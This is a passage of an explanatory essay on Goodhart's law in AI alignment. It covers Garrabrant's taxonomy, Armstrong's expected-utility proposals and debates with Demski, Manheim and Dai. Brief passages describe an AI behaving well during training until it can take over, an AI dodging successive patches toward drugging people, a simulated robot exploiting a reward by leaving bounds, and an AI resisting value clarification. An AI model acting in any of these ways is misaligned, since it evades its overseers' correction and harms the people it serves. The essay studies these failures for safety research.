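# Stuart Armstrong on Goodhart's law and overoptimization

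## Goodhart's law and Garrabrant's four types

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a reliable guide to a goal once people optimize for it. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and people now apply it wherever someone uses a number as a proxy for something else. It interests AI safety researchers because engineers build AI systems to maximize a number that is rarely exactly what the engineers want. Between 2018 and 2020, Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher at Oxford, wrote a series of posts about Goodhart's law in AI for the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. He argued that much of the harm arises because the AI's objective leaves out things that people already know about their own goals.

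### From monetary targets to a general rule

Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, made the remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* traces the first reference to the law to one of his papers at the conference, on monetary management in the United Kingdom. Central banks at the time wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so each targeted a measure of the money supply that had so far moved in step with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown tended to be worst for the measure a country had targeted. Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A first-person account in his name, reposted on a central-banking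 blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Others made it a general rule. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." LessWrong's entry *Goodhart's Law* gives the usual reading in AI safety, which is that a proxy for something of value stops being a good proxy when it becomes the target of optimisation. The entry illustrates this with the story of a Soviet factory whose managers were graded on the number of shoes they produced, so they made large numbers of tiny ones.

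A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose a diner's true goal is a utility function U that scores every possible dinner out of ten. The diner cannot know U before eating, so they use the restaurant's online rating V, also out of ten, as a proxy. The gap between them, D = U − V, is negative when the rating overstates how good the dinner is. Expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. A restaurant with an even chance of a dinner worth 9 or a dinner worth 3 has an expected utility of 6, which is higher than that of a restaurant where dinner is always worth 5. A Goodhart effect is a breakdown in the relation between V and U caused by optimising V.

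In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms, each needing its own remedy. He illustrated each one with an example about height and basketball.

### Regressional Goodhart

In the simplest model the proxy is the goal plus random noise:

V = U + noise

A high score usually reflects both real quality and lucky noise, so picking the top score selects for luck as well as quality. In Garrabrant's example, height helps at basketball, but the best player is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well.

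For example, suppose a restaurant's true quality is equally likely to be 4, 5 or 6, and its rating is equally likely to be off by −1, 0 or +1, regardless of quality. There are then nine equally likely combinations of quality and error.

| Rating V | Possible true quality U | Average U | Average gap D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 6 | −1 |
| 6 | 5 or 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4, 5 or 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 or 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
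| 3 | 4 | 4 | +1 |

The errors cancel out across all restaurants, but a diner who books a place rated 7 gets a dinner worth 6. The top-rated restaurant is also not always the best one. If no restaurant in town is rated 7, a top-rated restaurant with a 6 is as likely to be worth 5 as 6, while a restaurant worth 6 may be rated only 5 because of an unlucky error.

Average quality still rises with the rating, so Garrabrant advises continuing to choose the restaurant with the highest score. He considers this type by far the most benign of the four and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all. A proxy that correlates more closely with the goal reduces it. Someone who also wants an accurate forecast can correct for the noise, for example by reading a 7 as a 6, or can choose with one proxy and estimate quality with a second whose errors are independent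 of the first's. Machine-learning researchers do the latter when they hold back part of their data for testing.

### Extremal Goodhart

A relationship that holds among ordinary cases can fail among extreme ones. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8'11" (2.72 metres) because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces, had little feeling in his legs and feet, and would have struggled to play basketball. People that tall are so rare that they barely affect the correlation between height and basketball skill, so the correlation doesn't indicate that the relationship fails at extreme heights.

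Garrabrant also gives an abstract version, in which U and V follow bell curves and are correlated, but only points where U² + V² is below some large number n can exist. If n is 100, each quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation is 0.8, then U averages about 4 among points with V = 5. At V = 9 the same trend would put U at 7.2, but the boundary keeps it below 4.4, and at V = 9.9 below about 1.4. Someone who draws a modest number of points and keeps the one with the highest V will also get a high U. With enough draws, the winner ends up close to V = 10, where the boundary overrides the correlation and keeps U near zero.

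The remedy is to choose an option whose proxy score is high but still within the range where somebody has checked the proxy against the goal. Garrabrant mentions quantilisation, which picks at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best one, and regularisation, which penalises solutions that are too extreme or elaborate.

### Causal Goodhart

Two things can be correlated without one causing the other. Someone who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players tend to be tall, and take up basketball. Playing improves their skill, which is the proxy, but doesn't change their height, which is the goal.

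This failure disappears when someone only selects among existing cases. A film director looking for tall extras could sensibly go to a basketball court. Garrabrant's own example is choosing between algorithms by their scores on test inputs, because the choice does not alter how well any of them performs. When the aim is to intervene, he recommends using statistical methods to work out the causal structure and checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it. He could not think of a good AI example, and thought that people mostly avoid the naive version of the mistake.

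### Adversarial Goodhart

The last mechanism needs a second agent with different aims. Once that agent knows which proxy the first is using, it has a reason to make high proxy scores coincide with what it wants. Aspiring professional players, for instance, might lie about their height. Garrabrant takes this to be the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. He also places under it one of the central worries of AI safety, that an AI with its own aims could do what people want throughout training, while it is too weak to do otherwise, and stop once it has the power to take over.

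He offers few remedies. One is to keep the proxy secret, as when an employer does not tell staff which figures count towards their evaluation. This can work against ordinary opponents, but he doubts it would work against a superintelligent one. The other is to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that adversaries have no room to add anything to the winning plan. He says this is not a good solution because it risks extremal failures. For example, the fastest possible trip to Mars would involve accelerations that would kill every passenger.

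### The 2018 paper and a complaint

Three months later Garrabrant and David Manheim, a policy researcher, made the scheme more formal in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). They imagine a regulator who cannot act on the true goal and so permits only those states of a system whose proxy score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects also require the regulator to intervene in the system, and adversarial effects require another agent.

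The paper also divides three of the types further. An extremal failure may come from an insufficient model, such as a straight line fitted to data whose curve is too slight to notice, or from a change of regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was designed for. Causal failures differ by whether the regulator intervenes on a cause that the goal and proxy share, on a link in the chain between them, or on the proxy itself. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills changes a shared cause of scores on two different tests, which is likely to weaken the correlation between them. A teacher who alters the grades intervenes on the proxy itself.

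For the adversarial type, Manheim and Garrabrant separate agents who exploit a regulator's metric from agents whom the regulator has given an incentive. They call failures of the second kind cobra effects, after a story from colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. They connect the first kind with Campbell's law, the claim that social indicators attract more corruption the more weight they carry in decisions. In their model of the first kind, the regulator's proxy is again the goal plus noise. The agent has a goal of its own, G, and favours states in which G multiplied by the noise is large. If G and the noise can each be +1 or −1, the agent keeps the states in which they are equal. G still averages zero across these states, so the agent has gained nothing yet. The regulator then selects for a high proxy score, which favours positive noise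 and discards the states in which both are −1. This leaves only states with G = +1, as the agent wanted.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the adversarial type is far too broad compared with the others, because it includes both executives who inflate reported earnings to collect a bonus and quite different kinds of badly designed rewards. Under one such reward, a simulated robot learned to walk out of bounds because ending the episode carried no penalty. Manheim replied in the comments that the 2018 paper had already acknowledged that this type was less clear than the rest. He added that his later work had led him to see every failure among several agents as a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, an adversarial failure also belongs to one of the other types, and the word "adversarial" only identifies who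 sets it off, not how it happens.

According to the same post, the regressional type is not Goodhart's law at all, because an imperfect measure has not collapsed if it is no worse at the top of its range. In the restaurant table, for example, a rating of 7 still indicates a better dinner than a rating of 6. The label matters less than the practical consequence, which is that noise this mild gives an AI no reason to hold back from maximising its proxy. Some proxies also do no harm even at their maximum, so the case for caution has to rest on other grounds.

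### Armstrong and the AI case

Armstrong wrote his posts as a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed on 16 April 2024 after the university's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its hiring and then declined to renew the remaining contracts. By then he had co-founded Aligned AI, a company that, according to the EA Forum's *Aligned AI* entry, launched in February 2022; Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, gives his position there as chief technology officer. His main posts on Goodhart's law, with two from 2021 that return to the subject, are:

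- 27 August 2018: *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*
- 3 April 2019: *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*
- 21 October 2019: *All I know is Goodhart*
- 19 December 2019: *When Goodharting is optimal*
- 28 February 2020: *If I were a well-intentioned AI… III: Extremal Goodhart*
- April 2020: *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?*
- 8 June 2021: *The reverse Goodhart problem*
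- 16 July 2021: *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*

In the April 2019 post, Armstrong argued that AIs do not have a Goodhart problem in quite the usual sense. The usual case involves a principal, such as the owners of a company, and an agent, such as its manager. Both know roughly what the true goal is, namely a successful company. Success is hard to measure, so the owners reward the manager for something they can measure, such as the share price. The manager has private aims, and the owners use this proxy to bring those aims closer to their own. The proxy has to be measurable to serve as a check on the manager.

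With an AI, the difficulty is defining the goal. Nobody can write down everything people want, and whatever V the designers write down becomes the AI's own motivation, so V does not have to be measurable. This assumes that the designers succeed in giving the AI the motivation they wrote. An AI that behaves well only until it can take over has private aims, and its designers then face the same problem as the company's owners.

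Owners who gave a manager a long and heavily qualified goal would only create more openings for misbehaviour, since the manager knows the business better than they do. Where the assumption holds, an AI motivated by V has no private aims to pursue through such openings, so its designers can include in V both their best guess at U and their uncertainty about that guess. Without the uncertainty, a correction such as "avoid X" achieves little, because the AI does almost exactly what it was going to do and narrowly misses X, which is the "closest unblocked strategy" of the post's title. With the uncertainty included, the AI can treat X as one example of the things people want it to avoid.

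## Maximising an average over the goals people might have

Armstrong first put numbers on this idea in August 2018, in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*. Many proposed solutions to Goodhart's law involve abandoning expected utility maximisation, and he set out to show that this can be unnecessary.

### A thousand things people might care about

His model has 1,005 variables, all starting at zero. People certainly care about 5 of them and want them as high as possible. They also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the AI doesn't know which 100. The AI has a budget of 1,000 to divide among the variables. Investing x in a variable appears to raise it to √x, since in Armstrong's example an investment of 200 produces a value of about 14. Quadrupling the investment therefore only doubles the variable.

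Let U be the mean of the 105 variables people care about. If the designers write down only the 5 they are sure of, V is the mean of those 5. The AI then puts 200 into each of them, which raises them, and therefore V, to about 14.1, and leaves the other 100 at zero. U is only 5 × 14.1 / 105, or about 0.67.

The designers could instead tell the AI to maximise the expected value of U. Each unknown variable has a one-in-ten chance of mattering, so it counts for a tenth as much as a known one. With square-root returns, the best plan raises each variable in proportion to how much it counts. The known variables reach about 8.2 and the unknown ones about 0.82. This uses a third of the budget on the known variables and two-thirds on the unknown ones. U comes to about 1.17, whichever 100 variables turn out to matter.

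Armstrong thought this still left out something people know, which is that human value is fragile: losing one important thing can ruin an outcome however good the rest is. He tried a version in which the true goal is the lowest of the 105 variables instead of their mean. In this version the AI raises all 1,005 variables to the same level, just under 1, because neglecting a single unknown variable would free only about a thousandth of the budget and carry a one-in-ten risk of scoring zero.

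| What the AI maximises | Each known variable | Each unknown variable | Mean of the 105 | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 5 | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.2 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These figures are calculated from Armstrong's set-up. His own graph shows an expected mean of 0.12 to 0.13, apparently because he divided by all 1,005 variables instead of 105.

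He also made up to 99 of the unknown variables "stiff", meaning that they need 40 times the investment to reach the same value. An AI maximising the expected mean invests very little in them. When few variables are stiff, an AI maximising the expected minimum invests mainly in the others, on the chance that people care about none of the stiff ones. With 40 stiff variables, people almost certainly care about at least one, so the AI has to raise all 1,005 variables together. Each further stiff variable then lowers the level that all of them can reach. Armstrong considered this second AI's behaviour much closer to what people would want.

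The caution can greatly reduce what the AI achieves. With square-root returns, the AI doesn't take the gamble Armstrong describes if a stiff variable needs 40 times the usual investment to reach a given level, because it would do better to fund even a single stiff variable in full. It takes the gamble, and stops at about 40 stiff variables, if the same investment raises a stiff variable to only a fortieth of the usual level, which means that reaching a given level takes 1,600 times the investment. The AI then spends over 98% of its budget on 40 stiff variables, of which people care about four on average, and every variable ends up at about 0.12 instead of 1.

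Armstrong pointed out that a "soft" minimum, which gives most weight to the lowest variables without ignoring the rest, could replace the strict minimum and allow less conservative trade-offs. He was less sure what to do without a ready-made list of 1,000 variables, or with a variable that people might want either higher or lower. In the comments he accepted that the model doesn't handle human values that change over time. Another commenter suspected that the real world has too many variables for any AI to do the calculation.

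### The nearest unblocked strategy

In April 2019 Armstrong applied the same idea to patching a bad goal. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the problem with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, giving people heroin becomes its best option, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine. When they penalise every prohibited drug, it looks for a new drug that isn't on the list. After later patches it plans to build a separate machine that administers heroin, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After one more penalty it goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Then it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and finds that it could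 alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

Each penalty leaves in place whatever made the last plan attractive. This is a problem when a plan has too many similar alternatives for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, banning the centre square would work, because the designers can check every other square.

Armstrong illustrated this with a simple example in which a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag. The robot loses one point for each turn it takes to get there, so with no other instructions it runs over a baby on the way. The designers add a 100-point penalty for running over babies. The robot then steers around the baby but crushes some vases, which people also valued.

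To have the robot treat the baby as only an example, Armstrong has people label some objects by hand, and the robot extrapolates from these. It estimates that people value about one object in six, at 10 points each, a tenth of the value of a baby. Faced with six types of unfamiliar object, its best route takes nine turns and crushes two of them, for an expected reward of

−9 − 10 × (2/6) ≈ −12.33

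Each unfamiliar object costs about 1.7 points in expectation, so the robot will crush one to save two turns but not to save one.

This depends on the estimate of one in six, and Armstrong thought people were often overconfident about their own values. They find it easier to say afterwards that the robot shouldn't have crushed the vase than to list everything it should avoid. He compared this to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a task will take even when they try to allow for that tendency.

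Suppose that, in hindsight, people value one object in three. They first estimate one in twelve. After the robot crushes too many objects, they raise the estimate to one in nine, and after repeated reminders that they underestimate, they raise it to one in six and stop. The robot can see that every correction has fallen short, so it goes straight to one in three. It now expects to lose 3.3 points for crushing an unfamiliar object, and it crushes only one.

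In this example people are wrong about a single proportion. Armstrong noted that they might also care about only one object of each type, or value some objects only in pairs. They may have forms of uncertainty that nobody has thought of yet, as was once true of the fragility of value. He accepted that the AI might be unable to model some of this, but concluded that no Goodhart problem remains if people account properly for all their uncertainty.

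### Demski's objections

Two months later Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned this conclusion in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). "Bayes" refers to Bayesian reasoning, which gives each hypothesis a probability and revises that probability as evidence arrives.

Demski started from the intuition that a weighted average of several roughly correct goals is just another roughly correct goal, so if such goals become dangerous when an AI optimises them hard, the average would too. It might withstand more optimisation before it failed, but he saw no reason to think it would fail less badly. Armstrong replied that designers can put more than a list of guesses into the average. For example, they can include the knowledge that losing a key variable causes steep losses. He thought he and Demski agreed that this reduces the problem, but said it wasn't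 clear whether such information could eliminate it.

A better average helps only if it is more accurate for the outcomes that affect the optimiser's choice. If V is within ε of U for every possible outcome, then maximising V loses at most 2ε of true value, because V can be at most ε too high for the chosen outcome and ε too low for the best one. The danger comes from high-scoring outcomes where V is badly wrong, which a powerful optimiser is likely to find.

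Demski's second objection was to realisability, the assumption that the true goal is among the candidates the AI considers. Bayesian methods often need this assumption for their strongest guarantees. Demski doubted that an AI's hypotheses could include the exact truth, because the AI is a small part of the world it reasons about. He also doubted that people have a single true utility function.

Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realisability. In his project of synthesising human preferences, he defined the desired utility function as the output of a fixed procedure, so a large enough set of candidates has to contain it. He added that designers don't have to foresee every problem, as long as they define something that will recognise problems when they come up. Demski still leaned towards methods that don't assume realisability, partly because an AI may not be able to work with such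 a huge set. Another commenter suggested a weaker condition, that every plan ruled out by people's real preferences is also ruled out by at least one candidate.

However, a very low score on one candidate goal may not stop the AI from choosing a plan. In a weighted average, the weight on the true goal sets the rate at which the AI trades it off against other goals, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the resources. Suppose scores on each goal range from 0 to 1, and the AI must choose between two plans. The first scores 0 on the true goal and 1 on all the others, and the second does the reverse. The AI will choose the first plan whenever the true goal's weight is below one half. Demski expected the plausible candidates to agree more than this because they would all fit the same evidence about people, but he had no proof that they would agree enough.

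He later gave the example of an AI that assigns a 50% probability to each of two goals, making paperclips and making staples. It could make a hybrid object that counts as both. But if a hybrid needs more than twice as much material as a paperclip or a staple, the AI does better to make only paperclips or only staples and ignore the other goal.

Armstrong had already replied that the general argument holds only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources. Suppose there are 100 units of material and two equally likely candidates for the true goal. The utility from either goal is the square root of the material devoted to it. Using everything for paperclips has an expected utility of 5, which is half of √100. An even split has an expected utility of √50, or about 7.1, so the AI serves both goals.

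This answer works well for dividing resources. It is weaker against a strange outcome that scores very high on most of the candidate goals but is worthless by the true one. Averaging avoids that outcome only if the loss on the true goal is large enough to outweigh the gains on the others. Demski wasn't sure he wanted to rely on assumptions about resources. He mentioned that an AI could instead multiply the candidates' scores together, each raised to the power of its weight, so that a zero on any of them makes the product zero. He expected that rule to have problems of its own.

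Demski also argued that regressional Goodhart calls for calibration, which Bayesian reasoning doesn't guarantee. An AI is calibrated if no systematic correction would improve its estimates. Suppose the options an AI scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated AI would learn to lower those scores, and might then choose an option it scores at 0.989. Calibration protects less well against extreme options, because the AI has rarely seen any. Armstrong didn't address calibration in his reply, but Demski noticed that the robot's jump to one in three resembles it.

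A team at AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, examined the regressional case in its *AISC team report* (2023). If an AI has the right beliefs about the errors in its proxy, it can choose the option with the highest expected true value U given the proxy score V, and on average that option will be as good as predicted. In one of the team's examples, the typical size of the error varies from option to option, so a very high score mostly indicates a large error. As the proxy score increases, the expected true value rises at first, then falls towards the average for all options. An AI with correct beliefs picks an option near the peak, but if its beliefs are wrong, its estimate of expected utility is a new proxy, and maximising it leads to the Goodhart problem again. The team doubted that adding beliefs about those beliefs would help.

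Demski's final point was that adversaries call for randomisation. In game theory, a player whose opponent can exploit a predictable choice often does best to choose at random, and maximising an average involves no such randomisation. Armstrong's reply did not address this point either. When a commenter on the 2018 post asked whether the model deals with adversarial agents, he had answered, "It doesn't, not really."

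### Causal errors and changes of regime

Manheim agreed with Demski that Armstrong's method can't fix regressional or extremal Goodhart by itself, but he defended it for causal Goodhart. Suppose designers mistake endorphins for the whole of human happiness. An AI that maximises endorphins might fill the universe with drugged rats. If the designers instead give half the weight to endorphins and half to something closer to life satisfaction, a satisfied life scores on both measures, because it also involves endorphins. The AI will prefer such lives to the rats as long as their endorphin levels are anywhere near as high. Manheim admitted that endorphins are such a poor goal that the AI would probably still choose the rats.

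Demski's paperclip example, a response to this argument, shows that two goals may have no good joint solution. Manheim thought causal errors were a special case, because acting on the real cause of something people want should also raise the measures that only correlate with it, but raising one of those measures directly may do nothing for the others. He hadn't worked out how to prove this and suggested testing it on causal graphs, which are diagrams of what causes what.

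A commenter on the 2018 post, apparently Manheim again, pointed out that the model leaves out regime changes, where optimisation alters how the known variables relate to one another. Armstrong answered that if designers expect such a change and include it in the utility function, the AI will become more conservative. This answer covers only the changes that designers think to include. Someone who had seen only people of ordinary height, for example, would have had little reason to expect what happened to Robert Wadlow.

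### Permanent uncertainty and waste

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety and decision theory, asked how the AI could discover that people had left something out. In his example, a certain kind of computation is terrible, but the designers tell the AI with complete confidence that its value is zero. Armstrong admitted that this part of his proposal was more an aspiration than a worked-out method.

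Dai also doubted that uncertainty about values would make an AI corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* explains that an AI could extract every update that its formula for moral uncertainty implies and then ignore its programmers. Armstrong replied that he was trying to design an AI that doesn't maximise a narrow V and doesn't behave too badly, not a corrigible one.

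He also said that by "uncertainty" he meant something closer to fuzziness, which no amount of information can remove. He later gave the example of someone who has never thought about population ethics. In 100 simulations that introduce them to the subject in slightly different ways, they endorse total utilitarianism 45 times, average utilitarianism 15 times and a compromise 40 times. Even though there is nothing more to learn about their potential opinions, somebody still has to decide what counts as their view.

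Dai replied that an AI with permanently fuzzy goals would forever use resources on things people might value but don't. In the 2018 model, for example, an AI that knew which 105 variables mattered could raise each of them to about 3.1, compared with a mean of 1.17 for the AI that only knows the odds. Dai thought that such waste on the scale of the universe could itself be a catastrophe unless people could shut the AI down in time. Safety would then depend mostly on corrigibility. Without it, the AI would have a reason to stop people from clarifying their values, because they might then want to change its goals.

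Armstrong accepted that there would be a loss, but thought it was better than the likely failure of maximising a single wrong candidate. He was working separately on ways to find people's actual values. This answer doesn't cover how people would keep control of the AI while that work continued. He added that the loss is easier to accept if human values have diminishing returns to resources, as he believed. With square-root returns, an AI that wastes three-quarters of its resources still achieves half of the possible value, compared with a quarter under linear returns.

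## What knowledge of human preferences adds

In the 2018 model, the AI knew how many variables people cared about and how likely each variable was to be one of them. In October 2019, Armstrong asked how well an AI could do if it knew only that Goodhart's law exists.

### A single fact about the gap

*All I know is Goodhart* starts with an AI that knows the proxy V but not the gap D = U − V. Whatever policy the AI follows, the true value it can expect is

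E(U) = E(V) + E(D)

Suppose the AI thinks each possible gap D is exactly as likely as its opposite, −D. The possible gaps then cancel out, so E(D) is zero for every policy and the AI maximises V, just as it would if it thought the proxy were perfect.

People who worry about Goodhart's law usually believe something stronger, which is that maximising V leaves them worse off than some default policy would:

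E(U | default) > E(U | V-maximiser)

Replacing U with V + D and rearranging gives

E(D | default) − E(D | V-maximiser) > E(V | V-maximiser) − E(V | default)

The right-hand side is the proxy score gained by maximising V, which can't be negative, so the gap must fall by more than the proxy rises. If D meets this condition, −D does not, and for many gaps neither does. The condition therefore rules out at least half of the possible gaps. Geometrically, a flat boundary divides the space of possible gaps, and the AI discards those on one side. The remaining gaps no longer cancel out, so the AI now maximises V plus their average, which counts heavily against the V-maximising policy.

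Armstrong's example is a nail factory, where U is the number of real nails and V is the number of straight pieces of metal. Suppose the factory normally makes 100 pieces, all of them nails, and a V-maximiser would make 10,000 pieces, none of them nails. The gap U − V falls from 0 to −10,000 while V rises by 9,900, so U meets the condition. The mirror image of U is 2V − U, twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which rises from 100 to 20,000 when V is maximised. An AI with symmetric beliefs has to give this odd goal the same weight as U, but the condition rules the odd goal out.

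In 2021 Armstrong used the term "reverse Goodhart problem" for cases where the true goal rises even faster than the proxy as the AI optimises the proxy. Some cases are less contrived than 2V − U. For example, someone who wants the highest total welfare might use the welfare of the worst-off as a proxy, and total welfare might then rise more than the proxy does. Armstrong concluded that anyone who expects a Goodhart disaster already knows something particular about U.

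A commenter on the 2021 post thought that less knowledge would be enough, because there is usually no reason for U and V to stay correlated far outside ordinary conditions, so U should return to its average. That would be a disaster only if the average is much worse than the present. A commenter on the October post had argued that it is, because the world already scores unusually high on human values and an unrelated change would probably lower the score. But the world's high score is also a fact about what people value, which supports Armstrong's conclusion.

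But the condition is weak on its own. Suppose the factory could follow a second extreme policy that makes 9,999 pieces of metal, and that this policy's gap is unrelated to the V-maximiser's. The condition doesn't affect the second policy's gap, which still averages zero, so the AI will choose that policy. When a commenter raised this problem, Armstrong replied, "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information". The commenter suggested assuming that the default beats every policy with too high a proxy score, but suspected that this might be a complicated way of telling the AI to stop at "good enough".

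Another commenter showed why an AI might not know when to stop increasing a proxy. Suppose U is x + 2y, and y has always been 10, so people use x as their proxy. Raising x from 2 to 10 raises U from 22 to 30. But x and y share a pool of 20 units, so raising x to 20 reduces y to 0 and U to 20. Even if the AI knew that Goodhart's law applied, it wouldn't know from that to stop at 10. Armstrong agreed that finding a good U would take other information, and he set out to add more of it.

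### When ignoring a goal is the best policy

Two months later, Armstrong (2019) argued in *When Goodharting is optimal* that some behaviour that looks like a Goodhart failure is the best an AI can do. In his example, a robot can stand on a left, middle or right square. One candidate goal gives it a point for each turn it spends on the left square, and the other gives it a point for each turn on the right. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the left goal and 49.9% to the right goal, so its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

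It seems wrong that such a small difference should make the right goal irrelevant. In reply, Armstrong considers someone who wants only the right goal and has to choose the robot's rule before learning which goal will be more probable. If the robot always serves the more probable goal, this person has an even chance of earning a point each turn, an average of half a point. If it walks back and forth, it spends one turn in four on the right, for an average of a quarter of a point. Longer stays on each side bring the average closer to a half, but it never reaches a half because crossing the middle wastes turns. The same reasoning applies to someone who wants only the left goal. Both would therefore agree in advance that the robot should always serve the more probable goal, though one of them would regret it afterwards.

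If this policy is acceptable, the fear of Goodhart effects must come from ways in which human goals differ from the robot's. Armstrong listed four conditions under which he thought people shouldn't unduly fear them:

1. The AI maximises the probability-weighted average of the candidate goals, not just the most probable one.
2. The ideal goal is among the candidates, and nothing unfairly lowers its probability.
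3. The AI puts all the candidates on a comparable scale.
4. If the ideal goal has diminishing returns, the AI's candidates include them.

An AI that is unsure of its goal needs to average over the possibilities. It might be 40% sure of a goal that favours one plan and 30% sure of each of two goals that favour another. If it followed only the most probable goal, it would ignore a 60% chance that the other plan is better.

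An unlikely goal can dominate the average if its scores are high enough. If one candidate goal has a probability of 99% and scores at most 1, while another has a probability of 1% and can score 1,000, the AI will pursue the second. Armstrong thought this explained some extremal Goodhart failures, in which a candidate reaches enormous values in situations nobody foresaw. He thought rescaling the candidates would remove the problem entirely, although each standard method adds small distortions. Rescaling stops one candidate's score for a strange outcome from swamping the other candidates, but that outcome still gets the candidate's top score.

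To test diminishing returns, Armstrong changed the rewards so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there earns 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. This falls so slowly that after 1,000 turns, a turn still earns about an eighth of a point. He also had the robot discount later rewards slightly, because otherwise it could put off either square forever and would have no best policy. The robot then returns to both squares infinitely often, whatever the discount rate and however unequal the probabilities, as long as neither probability is zero.

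Armstrong thought this explained much of the fear of Goodhart's law. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't as good as one with both, and a universe without anyone like us is a failure, not just a zero on a scale. People know this, but they tend to imagine the AI's possible goals as linear.

The result does not limit how long the robot may neglect a goal. Ignoring the turns lost in crossing, a robot that gives the left goal a 50.1% probability would do better to switch to the right after two turns. At 90% it would stay on the left for about 3,000 turns, and at 99% for more than 10⁴² turns. Diminishing returns this weak protect the true goal only if the AI already considers it reasonably likely. Returns that diminish faster, such as the square roots in the 2018 model, protect it much sooner. A commenter pointed out that the exact rate at which returns diminish might be hard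 to infer, and that candidates with slowly diminishing returns could dominate an average. Armstrong again proposed rescaling them.

Goodhart effects also depend on whether the candidate goals are compatible. Armstrong added squares where the robot could serve both goals at once, and in another version squares where serving one harms the other. With the original probabilities, the expected values per turn are:

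| Where the robot stays | Left goal | Right goal | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left square | 1 | 0 | 0.501 |
| Right square | 0 | 1 | 0.499 |
| Compromise favouring left | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6002 |
| Compromise favouring right | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5998 |
| Conflict favouring left | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.7016 |
| Conflict favouring right | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6984 |

When a compromise is available, the robot takes it without being told to be fair, and prefers it to the left square until it gives the left goal a probability above 62.5%. A small error in the probabilities also does less harm. If it sends the robot to the wrong compromise square, the true goal scores 0.5 instead of 0.7. The score would be 0 instead of 1 with only the plain squares, and −0.1 instead of 1.5 with the conflict squares.

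A reviewer worried that limited resources would usually put goals in conflict. Armstrong disagreed, since most of the economy involves gains from trade under limited resources. He was more concerned about goals that directly oppose each other, such as filling the world with flourishing lives and the negative utilitarian aim of minimising suffering.

Rohin Shah noted in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, that the robot can never learn which goal is right. If it could, acting on either the most probable goal or the average would almost always be a mistake. For example, a robot that could spend one turn asking would earn a full point on each later turn instead of about half. Armstrong agreed that it is a mistake to treat a learning process as if it weren't one. His four conditions therefore apply to the uncertainty that remains when the AI has nothing more to learn.

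### Building the goal from what people already think

Armstrong thought the condition about the ideal goal would be the hardest to meet, because proxies tend to be too simple and methods that learn from data usually favour simple explanations. For example, if each extra binary digit in a goal's description halves its starting probability, a goal that takes twenty more digits starts out about a million times less likely. At worst, the ideal goal isn't among the candidates, which was Demski's objection about realisability.

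Six months earlier, in June 2019, Armstrong had published his most detailed attempt to deal with this, Research Agenda v0.9. It describes a procedure for building a utility function from one person's preferences at a single point in time. He estimated that the agenda had at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI, and that there was a 95% chance some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches.

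The agenda grew out of an earlier proof that an AI can't work out what people want just by watching them. Armstrong explained in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) that behaviour doesn't reveal both a person's preferences and how rational they are. Someone who wants to win at chess and always finds the best move plays the same way as someone who wants to lose and always picks the worst move for losing. Favouring the simplest explanation doesn't separate preferences from rationality either, so the designers have to supply an assumption about what counts as a preference. Armstrong calls this assumption normative because the designers choose it rather than discover it.

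Armstrong locates preferences in people's mental models, the small pictures of the world they use when they judge one thing better than another. A partial preference is one such judgment, and it compares two situations that differ in a single respect. For example, someone might picture a trip to the cinema and prefer to take a friend. The picture leaves out nearly all of the universe, so the preference isn't a general rule, but it is real and has a certain strength.

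People have few such thoughts in mind at any moment. The AI would therefore also have to establish what they would think if someone asked them a short hypothetical question, one brief enough not to talk them into a new opinion. It would then turn these fragments into a utility function roughly as follows:

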